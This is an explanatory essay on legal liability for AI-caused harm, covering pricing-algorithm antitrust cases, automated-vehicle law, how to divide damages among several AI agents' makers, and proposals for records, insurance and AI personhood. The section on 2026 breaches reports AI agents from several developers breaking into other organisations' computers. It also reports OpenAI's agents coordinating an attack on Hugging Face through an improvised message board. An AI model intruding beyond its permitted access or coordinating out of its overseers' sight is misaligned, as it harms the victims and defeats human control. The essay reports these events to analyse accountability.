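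The first federal appeals court ruling on shared pricing software was the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). Las Vegas hotels had licensed a program from Cendyn, which advertised that customers accepted its recommended room rates 90% of the time. The hotels adopted it at different times between 2004 and about 2014. Hotel guests at first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use it, but on appeal they dropped that claim and argued instead that the separate licences had raised prices "in the aggregate".

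The court replied that antitrust law provides no way to evaluate independent agreements in the aggregate. It compared Cendyn to a market research firm that several hotels hire. Each hotel learns what customers want, and might charge more as a result, but still has an incentive to compete. The court said its analysis might change if the software shared the hotels' confidential information. It also left open what would happen if a hotel gave an outside company binding control of its prices.

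The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objects that the ruling exempts shared software from scrutiny, even though experts agree that such software can raise prices and make collusion easier. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026).

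In July 2026, the Third Circuit allowed a similar case to proceed against Atlantic City casino-hotels, which had also used Cendyn's software. Their guests alleged that the program processed each hotel's private data "along with" its competitors' data. They also said the hotels had stopped keeping rooms cheap to attract gamblers. That change might suggest an agreement, since a casino that raised its rates alone would risk losing gamblers to its neighbours. The court did not find that the hotels colluded, but the guests can now try to prove it.

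| Case | Did the claimants allege that the software used competitors' private data? | Did they allege an agreement among competitors? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage | Yes | Yes | Settled |
| Las Vegas hotels | No | Dropped on appeal | Dismissed |
| Atlantic City hotels | Yes | Yes | Can proceed |

The Third and Ninth Circuits answered different questions about algorithmic price-fixing, because the Las Vegas guests in the Ninth Circuit had dropped the claim that the Third Circuit let the Atlantic City guests pursue. *Leaving Las Vegas* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) nevertheless presents the Third Circuit as breaking from the Ninth, and *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) says the Supreme Court might now step in. Holland & Knight (2026) sees the pooling of competitors' private data as the emerging dividing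 line.

There is a good economic reason to draw the line there. A hotel that is half empty on a Friday would normally cut its price in case its neighbours are half empty too. If the software has data showing that the neighbours are full, it can recommend keeping the price where it is.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, goes further than federal law. It covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, public or private. The law prohibits using such a method as part of a conspiracy, and it prohibits coercing someone into adopting the price the method recommends. The coercion rule does not require an agreement among competitors. The law also makes it easier to begin a case, because claimants no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

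As of late 2026, using the same algorithm as a competitor is not illegal in itself under federal law or AB 325. A hotel that freely follows the algorithm's advice, without any agreement with its competitors, is still likely to avoid liability.

### One company for each automated vehicle

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a responsible company to be identified before anything goes wrong. The government must authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself, and each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company of good repute and sound finances that answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The Act's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

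While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. If no one is in the driver's seat, a licensed operator takes on extra duties. The regulator can fine the responsible company, order changes or suspend the authorisation. A company that hides safety information can be guilty of a crime, and so can its senior managers.

Compensation is handled separately under a 2018 Act. The insurer pays people injured by an insured car that was driving itself, then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim does not have to find out whether the cause was a sensor, a software update or another company's map. The government aims to have the full authorisation scheme working in the second half of 2027.

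California relies more on permits and ordinary lawsuits. A manufacturer of driverless cars needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee. An injured person usually has to prove negligence or a defective product. Since July 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice, which is not a fine, when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The DMV can restrict a company's permit, as it did when it banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Emergency officials can also order a company to keep its whole fleet out of an area.

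Both systems work well for a fleet with one owner, but neither treats several companies' cars as a unit. Suppose cars from three manufacturers block a narrow street by waiting for each other, and an ambulance arrives late. Each car may have behaved as a careful driver would, so it would be hard to show that any manufacturer had failed. The UK Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. They could conclude that the problem lay in how the cars interacted, but they could not make anyone pay for it.

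### Dividing one loss among several companies

When several companies are at fault for the same harm, a court has to decide how much each pays. Suppose a homeowner asks an AI assistant made by Company X to manage the heating. The assistant gets the outdoor temperature from Company Y's weather agent and passes it to Company Z's boiler agent. The weather agent reports "30", meaning 30°F, just below freezing. The boiler agent reads this as 30°C, a hot day, and turns the heating off. The pipes freeze and burst, causing $30,000 of damage.

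A court might find all three companies careless. Company Y left out the unit, Company Z did not check it, and Company X let the two agents work together without testing them. The table shows what each would pay if Company Y went bankrupt.

| Company | Share of the fault | Pays if each owes only its own share | Pays if they are jointly liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Y (bankrupt) | 50% | $0 | $0 |
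| Z | 30% | $9,000 | $18,000 |
| Homeowner receives | | $15,000 | $30,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the homeowner can collect the whole $30,000 from either of the solvent companies, which can then ask the other to contribute. The last column shows the result if they split Company Y's share in proportion to their own fault. The rule protects the homeowner from a wrongdoer's bankruptcy, but a company with a small part in the harm may have to pay for most of it. Many US states have restricted the rule for this reason. In California, for example, it generally covers financial losses but not pain and suffering.

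Sometimes only one company caused the harm and nobody can tell which. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the claimant said she had developed a tumour because her mother took the drug DES while pregnant. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and she could not identify the maker of her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court held that if she sued companies that together had a substantial share of the market, each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved it could not have made the pills.

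Suppose three such companies have 40%, 30% and 20% of the market, and a claimant's loss is $100,000. They pay $40,000, $30,000 and $20,000. The claimant does not recover the remaining $10,000 because the other makers are not in court. A company may pay someone it never harmed, but over many cases its total payments should roughly match the harm its pills caused.

Market-share liability works only if the products are equally dangerous. It might suit a case where several firms ran copies of the same AI model and one unidentified copy deleted a customer's files. It would not suit the case of the burst pipes, because the three agents caused the damage together and their makers' market shares do not measure how much each agent contributed.

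Neither rule makes anyone liable for a harm that arises without wrongdoing. Joint liability divides damages among parties that are already liable, and the companies in *Sindell* had all allegedly sold a defective drug. If each maker in the heating example had taken reasonable care, the homeowner could recover damages only under a form of liability that does not depend on fault.

### Agents that combine while they are running

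California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Company X could not avoid liability by saying that its assistant chose the other two agents on its own. But the homeowner would still have to prove a case against the company. The Indian Express notes that a defendant can also argue that its own conduct did not cause the injury or that others share responsibility.

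The European Union's new product liability directive lets people claim compensation regardless of fault. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

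Several of the directive's rules would help a claimant in the case of the burst pipes. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it. A weather agent that works perfectly alone could therefore be defective if it gives other agents a number without a unit. The court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly liable to the victim.

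The directive covers only individual people and only some kinds of loss, such as injury and damage to private property. A business whose systems an AI agent broke into would need another legal basis for its claim.

Anita Srinivasan, in a June 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, argues that laws like these assume a single AI system with an identifiable developer. She finds three gaps when one agent chooses others from different companies while it is running:

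- Product liability law has a doctrine for components, but it assumes that someone decided in advance which parts to put together. A court would have to decide whether Company X had "assembled" a product whose parts it never chose.
- An employer is liable for an employee's acts because it authorised the work. The homeowner authorised the assistant, but no person authorised it to use the boiler agent, so the chain of authority breaks.
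- Joint liability requires a court to work out what each company contributed. Most systems with several agents keep no record of what the agents told each other, so the homeowner may never find out that a missing unit caused the damage.

AB 316 applies to any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI, which could include all three companies, so Srinivasan also seems too pessimistic in saying that it does not specify which of them loses the defence. A bigger problem is that each company can still blame the other two. A court can't test any of these excuses without a record of what happened, so the third gap matters most. The EU's rules on disclosure and presumptions narrow this gap, but a court still can't recover messages that nobody stored.

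### What lawyers said about the breaches of 2026

In 2026, AI systems belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computers. According to The Indian Express, lawyers thought any civil claims would most likely depend on negligence. The claimant would have to show that the company failed to take precautions against a foreseeable harm. The company might argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agents did, but each new incident makes that argument less convincing.

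Laws against hacking are harder to apply. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent, and law firms told their clients that no court had decided how to establish intent when a program breaks in without human direction. Attribution rules do not solve this, because there may be no employee who intended the intrusion. In August, a US appeal court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the Act against Perplexity, whose agents had entered private Amazon accounts. Those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling is of little help in cases where agents break in on their own.

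*Panel* (Keith, 2026) describes a Congressional Internet Caucus event where lawyers discussed the same problems. Participants warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful, though some offences require only recklessness. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said that lawyers would pursue companies rather than their models.

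Rieke's remark fits the attack on Hugging Face particularly well. The agents may have formed an organisation, but they all belonged to OpenAI, which has assets and can be sued. A negligence claim could focus on whether OpenAI had isolated the agents properly, monitored them and reacted quickly enough, so the court would not need to decide whether the agents' message board was a collective agent. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he does not plan to sue.

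### Keeping records and requiring insurance

Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record every time one agent hands work to another. The record would include the instructions, the output and each agent's developer, and a common identity standard would make the developer's name reliable. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a similar idea from Jordi Weinstock and his colleagues, who want risky agents to carry digital "dog tags" that name their owner and permissions. Weinstock and his colleagues would also keep high-risk agents without an identifiable owner away from anything dangerous.

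With such a record, a court could see that the weather agent had sent "30" without a unit, but not whether leaving out the unit was careless. Srinivasan therefore also wants lawmakers to say how developers should share liability. One of her options is to presume that the developer of the agent that chose the others is mainly responsible. That would give the homeowner an obvious company to sue and give Company X a reason to test which agents its assistant can safely use.

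Records of official handovers would miss other kinds of interaction. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a service that nobody intended as a message board. Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages, and cars in a narrow street just react to what is around them.

Compulsory insurance would help victims even if nobody could identify the wrongdoer. Keith reports a proposal to copy the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for US nuclear accidents. Each nuclear operator buys its own insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared pool. A similar pool for AI could pay for harm caused by a group of agents from different firms, without a court having to treat the group as a legal person.

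Insurers would find it difficult to price the insurance, partly because many AI systems may share the same weakness. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 systems, and each has a 1% chance a year of causing a $1 million loss. The expected cost is $10 million a year, so the insurer might charge each owner a little over $10,000 a year. If the systems fail independently, the insurer will pay for about ten losses in a typical year. But if they all share one flaw, it may pay nothing for decades and then owe $1 billion at once. A pool also makes careful companies pay for careless ones, unless premiums depend on each company's safety record.

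### Holding an AI system itself responsible

List thinks some AI systems could eventually be responsible for what they do, if they met the same three conditions that companies must meet. In 2021 he wrote that existing systems did not yet meet them. He answers the objection that people design these systems by saying that parents shape their children but are not usually responsible for what those children do as adults.

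List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they met the conditions or if people or companies took full responsibility for them. Either way, assets or insurance might have to back the arrangement. If neither option is realistic, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Strict liability is the most practical part of his proposal today because someone is liable even when everyone has been careful. But when several firms' agents cause harm together, lawmakers would still have to decide which owner or operator pays.

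Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, accepts that companies can be responsible but denies that this supports the case for machine responsibility. A machine's designers determine the beliefs and desires behind its choices, so he compares it to a victim of secret manipulation. A company is also designed, but its choices depend on human members who can use their own judgement. He allows that a machine might be responsible if its design left it enough freedom.

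It is hard to say how much freedom would be enough, since upbringing also shapes people's beliefs and desires. But Courtenage's argument points to a real difference between a company and a group of only AI agents. If a company's procedures lead it towards something terrible, its employees can refuse to carry them out. Some of OpenAI's agents also refused to join the attack, but a developer could train the tendency to refuse into or out of every copy at once.

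### Where the comparison with a company fails

Even if a single AI system could be responsible, a loose group of them would be a poor defendant. Suppose a court ordered the three agents in the heating example to pay $30,000 as a group. They have no money, and no procedure for deciding how to obey the order or avoid repeating the mistake. The group's membership is also unclear, because the assistant may use different agents tomorrow. In practice, the companies would have to pay, and the court would still have to divide liability among them. List's argument does not support suing such a group either, because he denies that random collections are agents.

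Lawmakers could require the group to have funds, a list of members and a way of making decisions, but the group would then be very like a company. Weinstock suggests treating agents that nobody can trace to a person roughly as the law treats corporations. However, a developer could put its riskiest agents into an "AI corporation" with little money, leaving victims unable to collect. Someone would also have to fund the corporation, which is difficult if the agents have no traceable owner.

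The comparison with a company works better when one firm controls the group. A dispatched fleet of cars has an owner that can change the cars' software, train its staff and pay damages. A company can be liable for a combination of small failings, as under the UK's corporate manslaughter law, because it has a duty to organise its activities safely. Companies X, Y and Z had no such duty for the group as a whole. Unless the law gives one of them that duty, a court can't normally add up three lapses that were each too minor to count as negligence.

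The law can often give someone that duty. The UK does so for each automated vehicle, and Srinivasan's presumption would place the duty on the developer of the agent that chooses the others. But there is no obvious candidate when cars from three manufacturers meet in a narrow street. The city could still require all the cars to follow the same rule about which one reverses first.
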